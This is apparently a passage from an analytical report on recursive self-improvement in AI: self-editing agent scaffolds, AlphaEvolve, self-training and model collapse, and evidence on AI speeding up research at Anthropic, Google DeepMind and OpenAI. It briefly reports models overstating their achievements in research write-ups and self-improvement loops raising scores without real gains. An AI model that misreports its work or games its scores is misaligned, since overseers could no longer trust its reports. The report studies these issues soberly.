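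The improver was scored on how well it could improve solutions to a puzzle. The puzzle labels strings of ten binary digits by whether certain hidden positions contain an odd number of ones, but some of the labels are wrong, and the solver has to work out the correct labels for new strings. With GPT-4, the first improver averaged about 61 per cent, and the average rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. One improver, after four rounds, also did better than the original on five other problems. It scored 75 per cent on a standard logic problem, compared with 21 per cent for the original, but only 22.1 compared with 20.6 on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

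With weaker models, the same loop lowered scores. GPT-3.5 started slightly ahead of GPT-4, at 65 per cent, but its average then fell, and only 3 of its 25 runs gained 3 per cent or more. Some of its edits, such as one that replaced strings at random in a few lines of code, did little harm to the short puzzle solutions but damaged the longer improver. Sometimes it settled on an improver that returned its input unchanged, which ended progress. The scores of Mixtral, an open model, fell more slowly because most of its edits did almost nothing. So whether this kind of loop raises or lowers scores can depend on the model inside it, which the loop doesn't change.

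STOP kept only one improver at a time, so a bad edit could spoil everything after it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept an archive instead. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
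3. The new version attempts 10 coding tasks, and if it does well enough it attempts more.
4. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

The system ran for 80 rounds, with a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, making the edits. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems to fix, rose from 20 to 50 per cent in about two weeks. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Many of the edits were changes a good engineer might make, such as viewing selected lines instead of a whole file, or making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. The final SWE-bench agent descended from two versions that had scored worse than their parents, which a system that kept only improvements would have discarded.

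The gains also carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older model, switching from the original scaffold to the evolved one raised the SWE-bench score from 19 to 59.5 per cent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose only from 23 to 33 per cent. Nobody knows whether a longer run would have produced larger gains.

A loop of this kind can also raise its score without improving, so some later experiments test rewrites on data the agent being rewritten never sees.

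Several successors changed how the search works. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine of late 2025, which chooses parents by how well their descendants have performed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

Earlier systems usually showed the agent one failed attempt at a time, which made it hard to tell whether the scaffold had a general fault or the task was just awkward. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can also compare an agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. Over 24 self-edits, with a fixed open model from the Qwen family, the system raised its score on about 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9 per cent with the same model and budget.

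The Mendel system's score on SWE-bench rose from 68.3 to 78.3 per cent, but that is only six more tasks out of 60 and could be luck. Its gain on Polyglot is much too large to be luck, and Liu and colleagues got about the same score on the full set of 225 tasks. On harder coding tasks that were not used to evolve the scaffold, its score rose from 16.7 to 26.7 per cent, while the Huxley-Gödel scaffold's score fell to 13.3 per cent. The system's Polyglot score is already 93 per cent, which leaves little room to measure further progress there.

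All these agents worked on code, so getting better at the test plausibly made them better at editing themselves. Getting better at writing poetry wouldn't help an agent do that. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also pointed out that the Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change the step that turned its failures into instructions for the next edit. They made this step editable and tried the new system on tasks other than coding.

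Over 100 rounds, the new system's accuracy at predicting whether conferences had accepted a paper rose from 0 to 71 per cent. The first agent scored zero because it failed to give its answers in the required format, and part of the early gain came from fixing that. The score for designing rewards to train a simulated robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372. On Polyglot, the system reached 26.7 per cent after 80 rounds, no better than the Darwin Gödel Machine.

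The hyperagents added useful features, including a record of scores and a memory of what they had tried. One entry records that an edit had overcorrected the paper reviewer, which now accepted 94 per cent of papers. The next entry contains a stricter procedure to fix this.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a loop could improve an agent that does AI research. The system, AIDE², ran for eight days in September 2026 or shortly before. It proposed 99 rewrites of the agent's scaffold and ran each version on research tasks with a fixed budget in dollars, so a version couldn't win by spending more. It kept or rejected each version based on its results on a hidden set of data. The loop accepted seven rewrites, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The company's own research agent, which people had spent two years developing,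 scored 0.749.

The final agent also matched or beat the human-built one on four outside benchmarks, including an unfamiliar task in weather forecasting. Much of its advantage seems to come from two changes. The agent alternates between different styles of solution instead of always refining the current best, and it gives the model a short summary of past attempts instead of the full history. The summaries made prompts about fifty times shorter on two of the benchmarks, which left money for more attempts.

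Some of the changes the loop kept were not useful. The final agent contains a rule meant to stop it choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule over past runs, it had never changed a choice. An agent from halfway through the run also did better than the final one on two of the outside benchmarks. Of two further runs of the whole experiment, one accepted only two rewrites and the other only four.

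### Improving parts of AI's own production

A better scaffold makes more of an existing model. Other systems have worked on the training code and chips that produce the next one.

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. Engineers give it a program, mark the parts it may change and supply an automatic way to score the result. Gemini models propose edits, the scorer runs each new version, and the best ones go into a pool that later proposals draw on. AlphaEvolve made one routine used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent, so the routine must have taken about a twentieth of the total. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. In addition, it simplified a circuit for a future AI chip.

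These gains feed back into AlphaEvolve, since it runs on Gemini and makes Gemini cheaper to train. But the feedback was weak. If each new model cut training time by another 1 per cent, it would take 69 models to halve it. The developers called the gains moderate and said that the loop took months. Such savings are still valuable to a company that spends billions on computing.

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a program in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code for a small language model and trains the model for five minutes. The agent keeps an edit only if the model then predicts unseen text better than before. Srikanth and colleagues call this the simplest form of such a search. In about two days Karpathy's agent tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together these cut the time needed to train a larger model to match GPT-2 by 11 per cent,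 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

That is a good result, because Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand. Five-minute trials favour changes that help early in training, but these changes carried over to a model twice as deep. The loop wasn't recursive, however. The commercial model that edited the code stayed the same, and the small model it improved was far too weak to do the editing.

### Models that train on their own output

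A model can also produce its own training data. Zelikman and colleagues describe a method in which a model attempts problems with known answers and is then trained on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Suppose a model gets 60 per cent of its answers right, and a checker passes every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones. About 94 per cent of the answers that pass are then correct, so the model trains on work that is better than its own average. AlphaZero had an even better checker, because the rules of chess and Go always determine who has won.

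When no answer key exists, a model can treat its most common answer to a question as correct and train on it. This can help if the model is right more often than not and its wrong answers differ from one another. It fails on questions where most attempts make the same mistake, because training then reinforces that mistake.

In SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT introduced in 2025, a model reads a passage, writes notes on it and updates its weights by training on those notes. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for notes that help it answer questions later without the passage. Its accuracy on these questions rose from about 33 to 47 per cent. But when the model made many such updates in succession, it did worse on the earlier passages. This loss is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because new training changes the same weights that store old knowledge.

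*RSI-Env* (November 2026) combined changes to the scaffold with changes to the weights. An agent began at 82 per cent on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and reached 85 after rewriting its scaffold. The updated system then wrote 48 training examples and trained a new version of its model on them, which raised the score to 88. This is one of the few experiments in which a system that had already improved itself went on to improve its own weights, but it had only two steps, each gaining three points. In the paper's other experiments, gains on the target test sometimes came with losses on other tests, and using a stronger model to direct the improvements didn't reliably help.

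A model that trains only on unfiltered output from its predecessors can get steadily worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this "model collapse" in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

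Rare subjects disappear first when each model learns from text written by the last. If 1 per cent of the original text concerns some subject and each model learns from 100 passages, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the first 100 mentions it. The next model then never learns about the subject and can't pass it on. Larger samples protect that subject, but there are always rarer ones. With 10,000 passages, a subject that makes up 0.01 per cent of the text has the same chance of being missed.

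Outside data can largely prevent this. When Shumailov's team kept 10 per cent of the original text in each generation's training data, the damage was much smaller. But Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on introspection, cite a finding that even a tiny share of synthetic data can stop a model from benefiting from a larger training set. Both findings concern unfiltered text. A developer who keeps only the model-written programs that pass their tests is adding information from outside the model.

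Feedback matters in the same way when the model's weights stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues report that the gains from Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, level off after a few rounds.

### Testing a claim from the end of 2025

El Louadi (2025) concluded in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that no architecture had "ever demonstrated sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement", and wrote that every experiment designed to test the idea had shown modest gains over one or two cycles, then quickly plateaued.

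The second statement was wrong when he made it, because the Darwin Gödel Machine had already run for 80 rounds and more than doubled its scores on both benchmarks. Results from the second half of 2026 make the statement even harder to defend. AIDE² accepted seven rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so it was still finding improvements late in its run.

His main evidence for the plateau was that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models stopped benefiting after two to four extra reasoning steps. But thinking longer about one question doesn't change the system, so this is little evidence about self-modification. He also noted that yearly gains on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose about fivefold. MMLU scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

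His first statement holds up better, because it requires self-improvement to be sustained, open-ended and autonomous all at once. People still determined a good deal in each of the longer experiments:

| System | Rounds | What the system couldn't change |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 | The model, the tests, the rules for choosing parents, and the step that wrote instructions for each edit |
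| Mendel Gödel Machine | 24 | The model, the tests and the rules of the search |
| Hyperagents | 80 to 200 | The model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rules for choosing parents |
| AIDE² | 99 | The models, the tests, the rule for accepting rewrites and the agent that wrote them |

They all ran without human help once started, so they partly meet the "autonomous" criterion. Whether they were "sustained" depends on the standard, since eight days is long for an experiment but very short compared with the history of AI research. None was fully open-ended, because each was scored on tasks that people had chosen and could not have improved its score after solving them all. *Hyperagents* acknowledges this limit and suggests having the system generate new tasks as it improves.

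El Louadi also argued that people define the goals, the search space and the ways of making changes. People still set the goals, but hyperagents can rewrite the procedure that produces their changes. He added that no leading model had invented a new architecture by itself, and these experiments don't refute that. In STOP, GPT-4 devised scaffolds that resembled ones researchers published only after its training data ended, but its scaffolds mostly adapted well-known search methods.

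As of late 2026, the claim is right about open-ended self-improvement but wrong about the rapid plateau. It also uses a stricter standard than most worries about self-improvement require.

### Improvement at a task and improvement at improving

Most of these scores measure how well a system does its job. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that a more capable agent isn't necessarily better at producing further gains. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a review of work in robotics, finds that most of that work reaches self-improvement, but few systems change the process by which they improve.

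In the main AIDE² run, each accepted rewrite became the agent edited in the next round, and Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement. But the company's human-built agent wrote all 99 rewrites. The agent being improved did none of the editing, so its gains couldn't help it make the next improvement. By this report's definition, the run was self-improvement by a wider system, but it wasn't recursive.

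A separate experiment tested recursion. The best agent from the first 50 steps wrote the rewrites in three new runs of 50 steps each, and the human-built agent wrote them in three others. The final scores were almost identical, averaging 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. Runs with the evolved agent got near their final level after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-built agent. If that difference were real, it would be a large gain in the speed of improvement, but three runs of each are too few to tell.

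The Darwin Gödel Machine offers somewhat better evidence. Zhang, Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original agent making every edit, instead of the improved agents. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, well below those of the full system. This suggests the improved agents were better editors, at least of code.

The clearest measurement comes from *Hyperagents*. To isolate an agent's skill at making improvements, it gives an editing agent 50 attempts to improve another agent while the editor stays fixed, and records the best gain. The task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems, was new to all the agents.

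| What came from earlier runs on other tasks | Gain in grading accuracy after 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| The agent that does the task | 10 points |
| The agent that does the editing | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

Nearly all the benefit came from the editing agent. It had learned to improve other agents while working on paper reviews and robots, and this skill carried over to mathematics. The Darwin Gödel Machine's editors produced no gains in mathematics, even after people had adapted them to the earlier tasks. This is evidence of a system getting better at making improvements.

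The size of the advantage is less certain. The starting agent again scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so an editor that knew to fix the format could easily make a large gain. In a longer comparison, both systems could keep changing their editors for 200 rounds. The one with experience from earlier runs reached 64 per cent and the one without it reached 61 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The earlier experience gave the system a head start, but there's little sign that it raised the level the system could eventually reach.

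One would expect this while the model stays fixed, because a better editor finds good scaffolds sooner but still searches among scaffolds for the same model. Going further requires changing the model, and there is much less evidence of recursion in that case. *RSI-Env* changed the model once, with 48 examples, and AlphaEvolve reduced Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. *Hyperagents* says that its results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

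More runs could settle some of this. The test with AIDE² would need many more repetitions and a full evaluation of each final agent. Srikanth and colleagues considered this too expensive, but the cost would be small for a company that trains leading models.

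## How much AI now speeds up AI development

AI companies run the whole loop that most of these experiments leave out. They train new models every few months, and their staff use each one to help build the next. By late 2026, the companies and outside evaluators had begun to publish measurements of how much this helps. These measurements are easy to overinterpret because progress can speed up for reasons unrelated to AI, and AI can make research faster once, as a better microscope might, without causing further acceleration.

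### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent over eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

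METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment agreed (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). They were far from certain, and a rate nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

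The result depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Using other methods, METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The result also depends on which models the graph includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the public models alone could show scores jumping when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models but otherwise rising at the old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a forum user who replotted the graph, found that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. A company that has moved to a larger size of model can't count on the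 same jump every year, so forecasts depend on how much of the rise came from the jump and how much from a steeper slope.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of that increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. AI would therefore have made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the pace has risen only to 1.4, the lower estimate, the same calculation gives about 1.3 times.

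METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

One such factor could be reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which taught models to work through a question at length before answering. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced such models. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's scores did not begin rising about twice as fast until late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

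This explanation fits the public scores about as well as METR's does. OpenAI's faster rate seems to have lasted well beyond the first reasoning models, so Anthropic's continued fast progress a year after its own change doesn't show that AI had become the cause. A second doubling at either company would be much harder to explain this way.

METR may have good evidence against this explanation, but the public can't see it. Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up. Outsiders can therefore examine the 1.9 figure but can't check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other AI developers. METR could say when a conclusion depended on redacted material, and it warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

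There is some reason to trust this estimate, because people who had expected little speed-up raised their own estimates after seeing the confidential data. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The precise figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the automation of research must plausibly be the cause. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

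In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra thinks the threshold for dramatic acceleration has been crossed. Estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9, so they can't show on their own whether it has.

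### More code is not the same as faster progress

Before METR's assessment, the best-known figures were about code. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality. There are several reasons why code can multiply without research going much faster:

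- Some of the code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that sharply reduced one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this, but no one would have spent four years on it.
- Code that passes its tests may still be poor. In March 2026 METR's researchers found that the people who maintain software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.
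- People have to review it. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if agents write code faster than people can read it.
- Research also needs experiments, and a training run takes no less time because an agent wrote the code for it in ten minutes.

The increase in code is still evidence of some gain. *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa 2026), a July note for METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold rise implies that coding agents more than double what an individual researcher gets done. As a simpler illustration, suppose research output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code, with everything else staying the same. Eight times the code then gives twice the output. If output is instead proportional to the sixth root, because most of the new code matters little, the gain is 41 per cent, and nobody has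 measured which root is right.

In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was the fourfold gain in output mentioned earlier, compared with having no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold gain on a strict reading would mean that AI is as useful to the company as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post considers a gain that large very unlikely. An employee who writes code four times as fast could easily answer "four" without meaning that all their work is four times as fast.

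In May, METR (2026) had already written that an earlier Anthropic survey offered little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's previous research had also shown that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

Anthropic's essay also tracks how well its models do particular parts of research work:

| Task | Earlier result | Later result | How Anthropic scored it |
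|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code that trains a small AI model | About 3 times faster (May 2025) | About 52 times faster (April 2026) | Timing, with fixed checks that the code still worked |
| Completing the most open-ended coding tasks | 26 per cent (late 2025) | 76 per cent (May 2026) | A Claude model judged whether the session succeeded |
| Choosing a better next step than a researcher did | 51 per cent (November 2025) | 64 per cent (April 2026) | A Claude model judged, knowing how the session turned out |

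The timing test is the most objective, and the improvement is very large. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same code four times faster. But the starting code evidently had much more room for improvement than a company's real training code does, and AlphaEvolve's gains on Gemini were far smaller.

The comparison with researchers' choices comes closer to measuring the judgement that people still supply, but it is weaker evidence. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, so the 64 per cent result doesn't mean that Claude usually has better judgement than the staff. The increase of 13 points is about twice its standard error, assuming the two results are independent, so there was probably a real increase, but it could be much smaller than 13 points.

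All three results show models getting better at research tasks, but none measures how much sooner the next model arrives. Neither does the time horizon, although it covers public models from several companies. In June 2026, Anthropic put the horizon's doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. These figures are good evidence that models are improving faster at tasks with checkable answers, whatever the reason.

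### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

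The model's published safety documentation likewise lists the company's warning levels for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. FutureSearch put the chance of a reported crossing by late 2027 at roughly 30 per cent.

AI may have kept the index rising at its old rate by offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Measuring that help would require knowing how fast the index would have risen without AI.

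In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave a different impression, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). The two statements may be compatible, because AI that helps to build its successor counts as recursive self-improvement in Ord's broad sense even if progress doesn't accelerate. The situation may also have changed within weeks, or Kavukcuoglu, who had a new model to promote, may have spoken imprecisely. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on a measured index.

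The contrast with Anthropic could be real, since the two companies may use AI differently or spend their computing power on different things. It could also arise because each company keeps its index in its own way. An outside team with METR's level of access to both companies could find out which explanation is right.

### Research without an answer key

Most of the evidence for acceleration comes from tasks whose results are easy to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most benchmarks of AI research also use such tasks, although research can be much more open-ended. Blind peer review is a poor alternative to these benchmarks because reviewers are overworked and their verdicts vary a lot by chance.

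*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two high-quality papers that hadn't yet been published, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers. Each agent had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors, who graded the work, rejected both results.

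Two papers are a small sample, and people may judge a rival answer harshly when they have spent months on the same question. Still, the failure is consistent with what Anthropic says about its own models: they are good at carrying out research that someone else has specified, but weaker at deciding what is worth doing.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

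The models also overstated their achievements in their write-ups. That would be a serious fault in a self-improving system, which could then build on improvements it hadn't made.

In an experiment that Anthropic published in April, its AI agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

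Much of the difference between these results probably comes from the human work the agents were measured against. Anthropic's agents had to beat a week's work by two people, while Epoch's had to match a method good enough to be worth copying. Anthropic's agents also had a score to improve, on a problem that people had chosen, and their result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

None of these failures rules out a doubled pace of AI development. People at Anthropic still choose the research directions, and AI could speed up everything that follows from their choices. Anthropic argues that this alone would speed up progress a lot, because major new ideas in AI arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling things up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But if agents can't find new training methods, people will still have to find them, and people aren't getting faster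 at that on their own.

### OpenAI's loss record

Benchmarks become less useful for measuring progress as models approach full marks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the best way to follow progress is to track how well models predict text after pretraining, before any further training. This measure doesn't have the same problem, and the paper reports OpenAI's own record on it.

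The measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. A model reads a text and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor scores zero. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then to 47.

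*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses the loss of 13 models on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of their training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate, but takes just under one at the new rate.

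Loss leaves out everything that models learn after pretraining, above all through reinforcement learning, so loss falling seven times as fast doesn't mean that AI is progressing seven times as fast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later; models became far more useful in those years.

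In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much AI progress doesn't show up in loss. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, those with equally good base models still improved about half as fast as the best ones overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, about half of recent progress wouldn't show up in loss.

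Broader measures of capability didn't speed up to match the steep part of the record. On 5 December METR hypothesized that this was because models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Part of the bend could also come from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz reports that Ord worried about this, though Mowshowitz doubts it. One concern is that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new method splits the same code into 10 per cent fewer tokens, an equally good model has the same total loss over fewer tokens, so a loss per token of 0.90 becomes 1.00. Without a correction, the change would have hidden real progress in 2024, making the flat part look flatter than it was, but it wouldn't explain the steep fall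 in 2026.

The record also does not show that AI caused the fall. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A company that fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated ideas and used the chips it had been buying in the meantime would produce a sudden, steep fall without help from AI. The fall should slow once the company had used up that backlog.

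A backlog seems the better explanation for now, partly because Pachocki puts AI's big contribution in the future. He wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If loss is still falling this fast at the end of that year, a backlog will be a much less convincing explanation.

A second company's record might help to separate the two. Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in reply on 4 December. It also shows loss falling over time, but Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable when their tokens and test data differ, though each company's trend is still informative.

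### Whether the acceleration feeds on itself

If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed and that AI is the main reason, the speedup could be the start of a runaway process or a single step up to a faster pace. After a single step, the AECI line would be steeper but still straight. Self-sustaining acceleration would keep bending it upwards, but a year of scores from a handful of models is too little data to tell a gentle curve from a straight line.

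Cotra points out that even a steady faster pace would require AI to contribute more and more, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose that each doubling of the efficiency of algorithms takes a doubling of research effort, and that both used to double once a year. If efficiency now doubles three times a year, effort has to grow eightfold each year. Hiring and new chips supply a twofold increase, so AI's contribution has to grow fourfold each year. If it stopped growing, progress would gradually fall back towards its old rate.

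Cotra also estimates how large that contribution must already be:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute and on the efficiency of algorithms. If each used to supply half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to grow three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding more efficient algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments is fixed, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour, because the gain is only the square root of the extra labour.
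3. Several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas, which raises the requirement to perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from the company's internal models, close to this estimate. But self-reports have the weaknesses that METR described in May, and the calculation magnifies any error in its starting figure. If AI makes overall progress 1.6 times as fast instead of twice as fast, efficiency has to grow 2.2 times as fast, and the required increase in labour falls to about fivefold.

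If the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips were 0.5, adding labour alone could at most double research effort, which would rule out a threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress. So if Cotra's estimate is right, a shortage of chips has so far been less of an obstacle than many sceptics expected, unless Anthropic also gave its researchers many more chips for experiments.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Compounding would require each gain in capability to keep speeding up research enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and the public data doesn't show that this happens.

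Anthropic also kept adding staff and computing power throughout the period METR studied. METR found that computing power didn't grow fast enough to explain the acceleration, but it didn't show that the acceleration would have continued without that growth. A company could test this directly by no longer adding people and chips and seeing whether its progress still sped up, but a company racing its rivals has little reason to try. Without such a test, the answer depends on indirect estimates such as the 15 per cent threshold. Applying that threshold requires knowing how much each new point of capability adds to research productivity, which the public still doesn't know.
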